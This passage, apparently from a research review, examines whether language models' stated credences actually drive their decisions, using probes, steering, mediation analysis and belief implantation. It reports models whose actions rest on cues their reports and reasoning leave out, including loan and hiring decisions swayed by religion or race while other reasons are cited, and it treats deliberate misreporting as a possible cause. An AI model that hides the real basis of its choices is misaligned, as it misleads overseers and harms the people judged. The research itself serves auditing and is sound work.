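Simple reversal wouldn't affect the screening-off test, because stocks on which the uncle holds the same view would still get the same forecast. But suppose he is wrong only about technology companies. The nephew would then give a 70% forecast both to technology stocks that the uncle expects to fall and to other stocks that he expects to rise. The uncle buys only the stocks he expects to rise, but 70% of each group rise, so his purchases pass the test even though the nephew's forecast isn't the uncle's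 credence.

### Why an ideal probe always passes

Suppose a probe gives the exact probability of illness for every list of activations, so that p̂ = Pr(θ = 1 | h), and the model computes its action from h, perhaps with some randomness. The model must then pass, because among patients with the same activations, the action is unrelated to illness. Any action passes for the same reason when the stated credence is accurate.

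For example, 1,000 patients might fall into four groups of 250, according to whether they are old and whether they have a prolonged QRS. Illness affects 10% of those with neither feature, 40% of those with one, and 70% of those with both. The model's activations contain both features, but its decisions don't depend on age. It treats 80% of patients with a prolonged QRS and 20% of the others. The table compares three probes of this model.

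| What the probe decodes | Credences it gives | Illness among treated | Illness among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 10%, 40%, 70% | 10%, 40%, 70% | 10%, 40%, 70% |
| QRS only | 25%, 55% | 25%, 55% | 25%, 55% |
| Age only | 25%, 55% | 34%, 64% | 16%, 46% |

The first probe is ideal, and the model passes the test with it even though the model never uses age. Its choices also change with the credence, as the second condition requires. It treats 20% of patients at a credence of 10%, 50% at 40% and 80% at 70%. The model appears to have three levels of belief, but its decisions distinguish only two kinds of patient. Only the second probe matches what the model acts on, and the test doesn't distinguish it from the first.

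The third probe is weak, and the model fails the test. The probe misses the QRS, so patients with the same probe output differ in the feature that the model acts on. A noisy report causes the same leakage, which would occur even if the model acted perfectly on its own belief.

If a probed credence leaves less dependence than the stated one, this may only mean that the probe predicts illness better.

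Training the probe to predict the model's action instead of the illness doesn't solve the problem, because an ideal probe of that kind also passes the test automatically. By Rosenbaum and Rubin's theorem on propensity scores, patients with the same probe output have the same chance of treatment, whatever else the model's activations contain.

The guarantee for an ideal probe holds only if h contains all the information about the illness that affects the action. A probe reads one layer at one token, but later layers can also use activations at earlier tokens. If the model decides in a separate conversation, it computes its action from different activations. In either case, h may omit some of this information, and even an ideal probe of h could then leave residual dependence.

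*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) estimates how close a probe is to ideal by placing its score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some simple inputs predict the target, and the ceiling is how well the whole input could predict it. No probe can beat the ceiling, because activations contain no information about the target that the input lacks. For example, if age and sex explain 20% of the variance in illness, the full description could explain 30%, and a probe explains 28%, then the probe recovers 80% of the difference between the floor and the ceiling.

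A probe's raw score can mislead if it isn't compared with the ceiling. In one of Garg's experiments, a change in the data lowered a probe's score from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about 80% of the available range both times. A probe score near the ceiling is a warning that almost any behaviour would pass the screening-off test.

### Information that never reaches the answer

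A model's activations can contain far more information than its answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about validity, though the correct answer to half of them was "no". A probe of its activations ranked valid items above invalid ones with a concordance of 0.964. Because the model's answer never varied, it would pass the screening-off test whatever credence was used.

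This information shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no", though never far enough to change its answer. When the researchers calibrated how they read that preference, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

In other cases, activations seem to contain information at positions where it has no effect on behaviour. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes could decode both an answer's correctness and the model's stated confidence at positions where altering the activations made no difference.

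### Probes on unfamiliar questions

A probe that accurately classifies statements on a new topic may still have learned something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of Meta's LLaMA 30B on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right about 81% to 83% of the time. On negated versions of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

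Many properties coincide with truth in a typical training set, such as being commonly believed, or being both true and free of negation. A probe for any of them would do well until it was applied to true statements that lack the property or false statements that have it. Similarly, a heart disease probe might learn to detect old age, which is correlated with illness in the training data, and give poor estimates for young patients.

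The problem is partly the choice of layer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements about cities ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, but generalised well to them from the middle layers on. Other failures persisted. A probe trained on statements that counted cities in a list of two had a concordance of 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on lists of five reached 0.82.

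A probe's best weights also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the best weights for simple facts were almost unrelated to the best weights without the question. A probe trained on activations from the credence prompt therefore may not work on activations from the decision prompt.

Some methods avoid labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, training minimises

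(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned to detect negation.

The method would be unsuitable for measuring credences even if it worked better. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes every output towards 0 or 1 however uncertain the model is. Smolin and Wilder's approach also requires no labels, but the latent belief it infers from a model's answers can take intermediate values.

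### More informative designs

An experimenter could train the probe on statements about geography, chemistry and other diseases, then apply it to the claim that a patient has structural heart disease. The probe could not learn from this training which signs predict heart disease, so its output would have to come from how the model represents the claim. A pass would then be better evidence, unless the probe was already close to the ceiling.

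The evidence on whether such probes transfer is mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks, though they transferred among tests of factual recall.

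Varied training data may help a probe transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying had a concordance of only about 0.28 on ordinary types of truth, but a probe trained on all the domains together did well on every dataset. If the screening-off test fails with a transferred probe, the result is still hard to interpret, because the probe may have transferred badly.

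An experimenter can predict a model's action from its stated and probed credences together. If including the probed credence doesn't improve the prediction made from the stated credence alone, the extra information the probe decodes probably doesn't affect the decision.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, made a similar comparison but used the probability a model gives its chosen answer instead of a probe. Four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in a separate pass. They then received the questions again with an option to abstain. In every model, answer probability and rated confidence together predicted abstention better than either did alone.

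The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the answer probabilities did, with a concordance of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But it predicted abstention slightly better in two of the four models. The most accurate credence therefore does not always predict decisions best, which is a reason not to choose a probe by its accuracy alone.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the two measures reflect partly separate signals. Two imperfect measures of a single belief would also each add information the other lacks, as Westfall and Yarkoni's work on personality questionnaires shows. But in Gemma 3 27B, the model's activations predicted much of the variation in each measure that the other didn't explain, so random error can't account for all of the difference. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites Miao and Ungar's related finding that the direction in activation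 space that best predicts accuracy is nearly orthogonal to the one behind stated confidence.

The strongest test compares predictions of the action from the credence alone with predictions from the credence and all the activations. If adding the activations improves the predictions at all, the credence doesn't screen off the evidence from the action. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations just before its original answers, when it couldn't yet abstain. These activations still predicted later abstention after they controlled for both measures of confidence, with a concordance of 0.77.

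It is unclear what this extra information concerns. A probe trained to detect right answers did not help to predict abstention once both measures were known, with a concordance of 0.51. This would fit a model whose credences screen off the world state but not the evidence. However, the probe was weak, with a concordance of only 0.59 for correctness, and could have missed relevant information. A test that does not depend on the probe would compare abstention with whether the original answers were right, among questions with the same confidence.

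An experimenter can also change the evidence and check whether the probe's output and the model's behaviour change together. When Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt, shifts in behaviour had a correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the probe's output, but only 0.22 with changes in the written reasoning. However, removing an article may have affected the probe's output and the forecast separately.

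### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes to compare beliefs with actions over a sequence of decisions. They analysed 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in 200 runs through a maze. The maze was a nine-by-nine text grid in which the model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

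The researchers trained separate probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They trained one set on the last three tokens of the prompt and another on the last three tokens of reasoning. They then multiplied the three probabilities and rescaled to exclude impossible combinations, which gave a decoded belief over the 142 possible states.

They also inferred what the model wanted. They fitted a value for each state, so that the model's actions tended to lead to states of higher value. This is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out an agent's goals from its behaviour. With the decoded belief and these values, they divided the expected regret of each action into two parts:

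- the **belief–action gap**, which is the expected value of the best single action under the decoded belief, minus that of the action the model took
- the **value of perfect information**, which is how much more the agent could expect if it learned the true state before choosing.

In the paper's worked example, the model moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has an expected value of 3.95, and an agent that knew the state could expect 5.34. The belief–action gap is 1.48 (3.95 − 2.47), the value of perfect information is 1.39 (5.34 − 3.95), and the total regret is their sum, 2.87.

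The next table gives the averages over all 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the researchers forced the model to act without reasoning.

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's actions were more consistent with its decoded beliefs, but those beliefs were less certain and less accurate. In states that the probes had not trained on, the most probable position was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the model's actions more consistent without giving it a sharper estimate of its situation.

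A less precise probe could produce some of this result by itself. When a decoded belief covers many positions, each action's expected value is averaged over all of them, so the actions' values become more similar. The gap then tends to shrink and the value of perfect information to rise, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. In the states new to the probes, the gap fell by 0.117 and the value of information rose by 0.088, so total regret hardly changed.

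The inferred values are another weak point. In new states, they predicted only 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after, while guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. If the values are wrong, sensible actions look inconsistent. The researchers also fitted separate values for the two conditions, so the two gaps are not quite on the same scale. Using one set of beliefs and values for both conditions would show how much of the fall came from the actions themselves.

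The belief–action gap measures inconsistency with inferred values and does not test conditional independence. Suppose the probe always gives equal probabilities to two cells. Moving up is better by 2 in the first cell, moving right is better by 2 in the second, and the model always makes the better move. Both moves have the same expected value under the decoded belief, so the gap is zero, but the move reveals exactly which cell the agent is in. Conversely, a model that always made the same inferior move at a given decoded belief would have a large gap, even though its moves would depend on nothing beyond that belief.

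### Correct reports, wrong moves

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about its surroundings, in separate passes. In a set of 13 decisions that included nine errors of various kinds, the model walked into a wall three times, and each time it correctly reported that the way it had chosen was blocked. These cases show that a model can report a fact correctly and still act against it. But three hand-picked cases can't show how common this is, and the model might have worked out the answer only when asked.

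On this task, reports were sometimes more accurate than probes. In 15 states, the model always reported correctly whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% depending on the direction. An experimenter therefore can't assume that the available probes will reveal more than the model's reports.

The model's changes of mind during reasoning also had little to do with corrected beliefs. The researchers interrupted the model at many points and asked what it would do and what it believed about six local facts. Across 682 changes in its preferred move, an answer about these facts became correct or incorrect only 14 times. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

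Okcu and colleagues then changed the text by combining the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move favoured by the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that grid 0.13 to 0.17. In another experiment, they added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched when it had given its original move a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

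Interventions on activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning, where a probe could predict how settled the model's decision was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with ones from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. They caution that these results apply only to the edits they tried and do not show that the model does not use the information at those tokens.

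None of these interventions changed only the model's beliefs about the maze. The added sentence named a move, the transplanted reasoning could contain conclusions as well as observations, and the edits to activations targeted the choice of move. The results show that the written reasoning strongly affects what the model does, but they don't establish whether its beliefs about the maze also affect it.

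## Testing causation by changing the credence

Whether a credence mediates a model's choices is a causal question, so an experimenter has to change the credence and see whether the action changes too.

### Chains and forks

In a causal graph, an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. In a *chain*, the evidence changes the credence, which changes the action:

evidence → stated credence → action.

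In a *fork*, the evidence changes a hidden state in the network, and that state separately produces both the report and the action:

stated credence ← hidden state → action.

Suppose the structure is a fork, in which a hidden state sets both the stated credence and the treatment rate, and that state has only two values. In one, the model states a credence of 0.2 and treats 30% of patients. In the other, it states 0.6 and treats 80%. Because each credence occurs in only one state, the action is independent of the evidence among patients with the same credence. A chain, in which the credence itself sets the treatment rate, would produce identical data if the percentages were the same. The two differ only if someone overwrites a 0.2 with a 0.6 before the model chooses. The model would then treat 80% of those patients in the chain, but still 30% in the fork.

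Yamin and colleagues elicited credences and decisions in separate conversations, which rules out a chain from the written number to the decision. The number can at most summarise a shared cause. Smolin and Wilder's latent-belief model assumes a fork of this kind, because it treats all sixteen answers as independent given the latent belief. But a good fit doesn't prove that there is a single state. A network could have one mechanism that turns evidence into numbers and another that turns it into choices, and if both computed the same risk, the data would look the same.

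All three structures in the table can pass the screening-off test.

| Structure | If we change the written number | If we change the state behind the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chain through the written number | The action changes | The report changes, and so does the action |
| Fork from one hidden state | The action stays the same | The report and the action both change |
| Separate states for report and action | The action stays the same | Only the report changes |

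In the second structure, a credence could mediate the choice if the hidden state is the credence and the evidence affects the action only through that state.

### Putting a credence in the prompt

The simplest intervention is to give the model a written credence. If that number fully mediates the choice, the model should act on it regardless of what the evidence suggests.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.5 probabilities and the loss from each kind of error. With a medium amount of reasoning, the model reliably chose the action with the lower expected loss. Without reasoning, it did so 87% to 90% of the time. They infer that when the reasoning model's actions didn't fit its separately stated credences, the cause probably wasn't an inability to work out the best action.

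The prompt in this experiment gives the model a probability and two costs, so the decision is an arithmetic problem. The experiment therefore shows that the model can act on a credence, but not that it does so when nobody supplies one.

A closer test would let the model state its credence and then alter the number before the model chooses, leaving the patient's description unchanged. Suppose the model wrote 0.4 and the experimenter changed it to 0.8. If the stated credence fully mediates the decision, the model should treat such patients as often as those it rated 0.8 itself. But the model might use the altered number as new evidence about the patient, so the edit could change its hidden belief as well as the text. Or it might ignore the number because it doesn't fit the description.

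Without altering the credence, Sun and colleagues found signs that a model's stated credence was not the whole cause of its choices. They compared the choices that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, made after stating a credence in the same conversation with those it made in a separate conversation. The model decided better when its report was in the conversation, though the reports were no more accurate. On a task with tables of past cases, its actions were on average better than the ones its reports implied. It may have used information in the tables that was missing from its reports, or it may have overstated every probability and compensated by requiring a higher number before acting.

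Sun and colleagues also used training as an intervention. They rewarded some copies of Qwen3-8B for accurate credences and others for good decisions, using the tables, hail forecasts and clinical notes. Training on credences made the reports more accurate, but decisions in separate conversations improved much less. Training on decisions improved the decisions but did little for the reports. If a single state produces both reports and decisions, and training had corrected that state, both should have improved. But training could instead have changed how the network turns the state into a reported credence or a choice, so the results don't rule out a fork. The results do show that correcting a model's reports need not correct its decisions.

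### Direct and indirect effects

An experimenter with access to a network's activations can try to change the hidden state directly. *Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at some layer to push them in a direction associated with, for example, high confidence. *Erasure* removes the activations' component along such a direction. If the state fully mediates the effect of the evidence, steering should change the report and the action together, and erasing the state completely should make the model treat all patients alike, because the evidence could no longer affect the action.

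Both methods can mislead. The direction may encode something besides the credence, such as a preference for one of the options, and a large edit may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to belief. Erasure may leave copies of the credence elsewhere, so an unchanged action doesn't prove that the credence had no effect. Adding a random vector of the same size is a useful control. In Okcu and colleagues' maze experiments, steering towards a particular move worked no better than this control.

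Even if steering changes the action, it may do so by several routes. To separate them, let s be 1 if the experimenter steers the model and 0 otherwise. Let M(s) be the model's confidence in each case, and let A(s, m) be 1 if the model abstains from answering when the steering is s and its confidence is m. Then, averaging over questions,

total effect = E[A(1, M(1))] − E[A(0, M(0))],

direct effect = E[A(1, M(0))] − E[A(0, M(0))],

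indirect effect = E[A(1, M(1))] − E[A(1, M(0))].

The direct effect is the effect steering would have if confidence stayed at its unsteered level. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of questions normally and 10% when steered, and would abstain on 35% if steered with its confidence held at the normal level. The total effect is −30 percentage points, of which −5 is direct and −25 is indirect. Full mediation requires a direct effect of zero on every question, because opposite effects on different questions could average to zero.

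The quantity A(1, M(0)) combines steering with the confidence that the model would have had without it. Nobody can observe the equivalent in a person. In a neural network, an experimenter can sometimes create it by steering the model while copying in the mediator's activations from an unsteered run, provided they know which activations those are. Otherwise, they have to estimate it by regression, which requires four assumptions about confounding:

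- Nothing unmeasured affects both the steering and the confidence.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both the steering and the action.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both the confidence and the action.
- The steering does not itself change any factor that affects both the confidence and the action.

The first two hold by design because the experimenter decides when to steer, but the other two can easily fail. If a steering vector also makes the model more inclined to answer, and that inclination raises both measured confidence and the chance of answering, the regression will attribute some of the inclination's effect to confidence.

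### Steering a model's willingness to answer

Kumaran and colleagues used steering to test whether confidence controls abstention in Gemma 3 27B.

1. They recorded the model's activations at the end of multiple-choice prompts in which abstaining was the fifth option.
2. Among questions it answered correctly, they selected 25 for which its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 for which the margin was small. The difference between the average activations of the two groups became the steering vector.
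3. They added or subtracted multiples of this vector while the model worked through 500 other questions.

Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme. If steering changed only whether the model answered, and not which answer it chose, the model was right on about 51% of the additional questions it answered at the high-confidence extreme. The state that the vector controlled was therefore only modestly related to accuracy.

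The mediation analysis considered two routes. The first was a shift in confidence, meaning the rise in the probability of the best answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining, compared with the same question without steering. The second was a shift in policy, meaning a change in how often the model abstained at a given level of confidence. They fitted

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂,

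where X is the strength of steering, M₁ the shift in confidence and M₂ the shift in policy. The coefficient c′ is the direct effect.

| Route | Change in log-odds per unit of steering | Reported share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.82 | |
| Through confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through policy | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | |

The direct effect of −0.32 is 39% of the total effect of −0.82, even though the two reported shares add up to 93.3%. The three routes add up to −1.09 rather than −0.82 because effects on log-odds don't sum exactly, as Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge. With both mediators held fixed, each unit of steering still multiplied the odds of abstaining by exp(−0.32), or 0.73. Taken at face value, this result is inconsistent with full mediation by confidence, though confidence is still the largest route.

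However, the confidence mediator is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Gemma chose whichever option had the highest probability, so it abstained when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The mediator is the change in the difference between these two probabilities. Any vector that altered the choice would also alter the mediator, even one that only encoded "choose option 5".

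The direct effect is hard to interpret for the same reason, since anything that affects the choice also affects the options' probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it may reflect interactions their model doesn't capture, or confidence that changes during the decision. A simpler possibility is that the regression fitted one curve to questions with different starting margins. Controlling for the questions' difficulty raised the share of the effect that goes through confidence to 71%, but it doesn't solve this problem.

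Another of their experiments shows why this mediator is weak. They told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention correlated at 0.63 with the threshold and −0.69 with the confidence they had measured earlier, when the model had no option to abstain. When they instead measured confidence as the highest answer probability in the threshold prompt, its correlation with abstention strengthened to −0.91 and the threshold's fell to 0.11. They concluded that this later measure already reflected the decision. The mediator in the steering analysis also came from a prompt that offered the option to abstain, so a better mediator would be the steered model's confidence on the same questions without that option.

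The threshold experiment changed the decision rule but not the earlier confidence. GPT-4o adjusted how often it abstained to the threshold, though not precisely. At a confidence of 80%, it already abstained half the time when the threshold was only 46%. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that varying the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 barely changed how often models abstained. A model may be able to apply a threshold it is given even if it doesn't work one out from penalties.

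### What stated confidence measures

In a later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) reduced the overlap between confidence and the option to abstain by having models answer a question and rate their confidence before any mention of abstaining. In a later prompt, Kumaran showed each model its answer and asked it to either commit to the answer, in which case a user would see it, or abstain.

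Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average difference in concordance of 0.16. In models that answered without reasoning, the probabilities of the answer tokens predicted both about equally well.

A difference of this kind can arise even if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6, confidence will predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median concordance 0.64) but had no consistent relationship with correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly measures readiness to commit to an answer.

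The remainder could also be a mistaken belief. Suppose a model takes a familiar name as a sign that its answer is right, when familiarity is irrelevant. It will report more confidence when the name is familiar and commit to those answers more often, without being right more often. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can count as confidence even if it is inaccurate. To distinguish a mistaken belief from readiness to commit, an experimenter could raise the penalty for errors before asking for the rating. This should reduce readiness to commit without reducing the model's belief that its answer is right.

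Kumaran also found a candidate for an internal state that drives both the rating and the choice. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of activations recorded just after the answer, before the model had seen the question about committing, predicted the later choice with a concordance of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the probe for the later choice reached 0.68. Much of the information that predicts the choice therefore appeared once the model had answered. Kumaran attributes the rating and the choice to a shared internal state and does not claim that the rating causes the choice.

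To test whether this state affects the choice, Kumaran compared activations for the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest. The difference gave one steering vector, and a similar comparison based on answer probabilities gave another. Kumaran then removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. Steering towards low stated confidence with the first vector raised abstention above its normal level of about 15%. Steering towards high confidence lowered abstention by less, perhaps because it had little room to fall.

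This is better evidence than the first steering study, because the vector came from activations recorded before abstaining was an option. But those activations already predicted the decision very well, so the vector may have represented an inclination to abstain as well as confidence.

The second vector also changed how often the model abstained. If it did so without changing the state behind stated confidence, that state is not the only mediator. However, perpendicular vectors can affect the same output, so the second vector may have changed stated confidence too. To check, an experimenter would have to ask for the confidence rating again while steering with the second vector.

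### Amplifying and implanting beliefs

Other experiments try to change what a model takes to be true about the world. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave models false claims and then asked them factual questions. One false claim was that the artist George Auriol worked in London, when he worked in Paris. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

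The researchers measured which answer was stronger inside the network by copying activations from the reasoning into a separate prompt, where they replaced the "x" that the model was asked to describe. They checked whether the description mentioned Paris or London. An answer's *belief dominance* is the share of positions and layers at which it appears in these descriptions. In Gemma 3 27B, the true answer led the false one by a median of 0.45 when the prompt contained no false claim. The lead was 0.34 when the false answer appeared in an unrelated sentence, but when the prompt asserted it as fact, the false answer led by 0.35.

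Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then took activations that decoded to the answer the model had not chosen and added them at regular intervals during its reasoning, stopping before the final answer. Across two models and two tasks, this moved the scores of the competing answers in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures include shifts of any size, so they don't show how often the model changed its answer.

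An activation that decodes to "London" might also make the word "London" more likely without changing the model's beliefs. A follow-up question could help distinguish these effects. If the model now believes that Auriol worked in London, it should also become more likely to say that his employers paid him in pounds.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used indirect questions like this to test beliefs implanted by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). For each of 24 false claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents about a world in which the claim was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Without mentioning the claim, they then asked the model to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.

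The trained models usually relied on the false claims in such tasks, except for the most absurd ones. Models that were only given a persuasive prompt also relied on the claims, but they often abandoned a claim when another model argued against it, while the trained models generally defended it. A prompt can therefore change a model's actions without giving it a lasting belief.

If an implanted belief affects choices only as a belief, it should change every action whose merit depends on the claim by as much as the new credence warrants, and leave other actions unchanged. Fine-tuning can have broader effects. Models fine-tuned without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each document brought up the false claim in answer to unrelated questions. Training can also teach an action directly, since a model that has read many recipes with "450°F" may write that temperature in its own recipes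 from habit.

Models also apply some implanted beliefs only in certain contexts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that such a model may be playing a role, and that checking whether it has acquired the belief requires the same methods as checking any other model's beliefs. An experimenter who knows what the training documents claimed therefore still doesn't know what credence they produced.

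Slocum and colleagues implanted claims using documents that presented them as simply true or false. To study degrees of belief, an experimenter could train one copy of a model on documents that put the rate of heart disease among patients with some sign at 10%, and another copy on documents that put it at 30%. If the same state causes both the model's reported credences and its decisions, the two copies should differ in both.

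### Confidence in an answer and credence about a patient

The two abstention studies concern a model's confidence in its own answer, while the decision to treat a patient depends on the credence that the patient is ill. These quantities differ even when the answer is a diagnosis. If a model diagnoses one patient as ill and another as healthy, each with confidence 0.7, its credences that they are ill are 0.7 and 0.3.

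| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in illness before steering | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After raising confidence in each diagnosis by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| After raising the credence in illness by 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Raising the model's confidence in each diagnosis should make it less likely to defer on either patient, while raising its credence in illness should make it more likely to treat both. So evidence that confidence controls abstention does not establish that credence in illness controls treatment. The experiments on belief dominance and implanted claims do involve claims about the world, but they measured which of two claims prevailed, not the model's credence in each.

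For the heart disease task, an experimenter could build a steering vector from patients with high and low stated credences, then apply it both when asking for a credence and when asking for a decision. Suppose that without steering the model treats 50% of patients at a credence of 0.4 and 75% at 0.6, and that steering moves a group of patients from 0.4 to 0.6. If the credence fully mediates the decision, the model should now treat 75% of them. If it treats 55%, the vector has changed the reported credence more than the state behind the decision. If it treats 95%, the vector has probably also affected the decision in some way other than through the credence. Because the two prompts differ, the experimenter would need to repeat the comparison with several vectors and strengths before attributing a mismatch to the model rather than to the steering.

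## Information missing from reports, and how far reports can be trusted

When a model fails the conditional-independence test, its action carries information about the world state that its stated credence lacks. Random error in the reports can cause this, as can the four problems in the table. Some of these problems can also occur without changing the test result, so a pass doesn't rule them out.

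| Problem | Effect on the test | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A cue affects the choice but not the stated number | Fails if the cue predicts the world state, otherwise passes | Changing only that cue changes the action but not the credence |
| Training has distorted the reports | Fails if different beliefs now get the same number, otherwise passes | A copy from before the training makes similar decisions but gives different reports |
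| The model reasons differently in the two conversations | Usually fails | The dependence disappears when both questions follow the same reasoning |
| The model misreports deliberately | Fails, unless its choices match the false report | The report changes when the reason to misreport goes away |

### Finding a cue that the report leaves out

In the opening example, the model stated 0.4 for every patient but treated exactly those with a telling sign on the electrocardiogram. An experimenter who didn't know which sign mattered could search for it in four steps.

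1. Predict the action from the credence alone.
2. Add one item of evidence, such as age, and measure how much the prediction improves on new patients. Do this separately for every item.
3. Keep the items that improve the prediction by more than chance would, allowing for the number of items tried.
4. For each of these, write two versions of every description that differ only in that item, and ask for a credence and an action for both.

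Step 4 is needed because items of evidence tend to occur together. Suppose 70% of the patients with the sign are over 65, compared with 30% of the others. The model will then treat 67% of the over-65s and 27% of younger patients, even though it ignores age. Adding the sign to a description would change the decision, but changing the age would not.

Step 4 also distinguishes an omitted cue from a noisy report. If reports are noisy, any item that shapes the model's belief helps predict its action, but adding the item to a description also changes the average report. If adding the sign raises the average report from 0.4 to 0.6, and the treatment rate rises to the level usual for a report of 0.6, the credence accounts for the effect. If the treatment rate rises while the average report stays at 0.4, the sign affects the choice in a way the report doesn't reflect.

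The search can miss cues that affect decisions only in combination. For example, a model that treated men with the sign and women without it might treat half of the men, half of the women, half of the patients with the sign and half of those without it, so neither cue would appear to matter on its own.

### Attributes that sway hiring and lending

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated a similar search but compared decisions with the model's written reasoning instead of a credence. The researchers had seven language models decide on job candidates, loan applications and university applicants. They used another model to suggest attributes that might affect the decision, based on 30 inputs for each task, and then generated versions of each application with and without an attribute. They flagged the attribute if it shifted decisions in one direction and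 was cited as a reason in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 was given two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, giving the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

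In the hiring task, all seven models had at least one unmentioned bias, with effects of 2.7 to 5.1 points. Nearly all of these biases favoured women or candidates whose details suggested they were Black. The effects are small, and the 95% intervals for a third of the effects across the three tasks include zero, so some may not be real.

Other hiring experiments have found larger effects. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender when prompts included realistic details, such as the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models also inferred race or gender from cues such as the candidate's college, but their reasoning showed no sign of this. Editing directions in the activations that correlated with race and gender usually reduced the bias to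 under 1%, which is evidence that the models' decisions depended on what they had inferred about race and gender.

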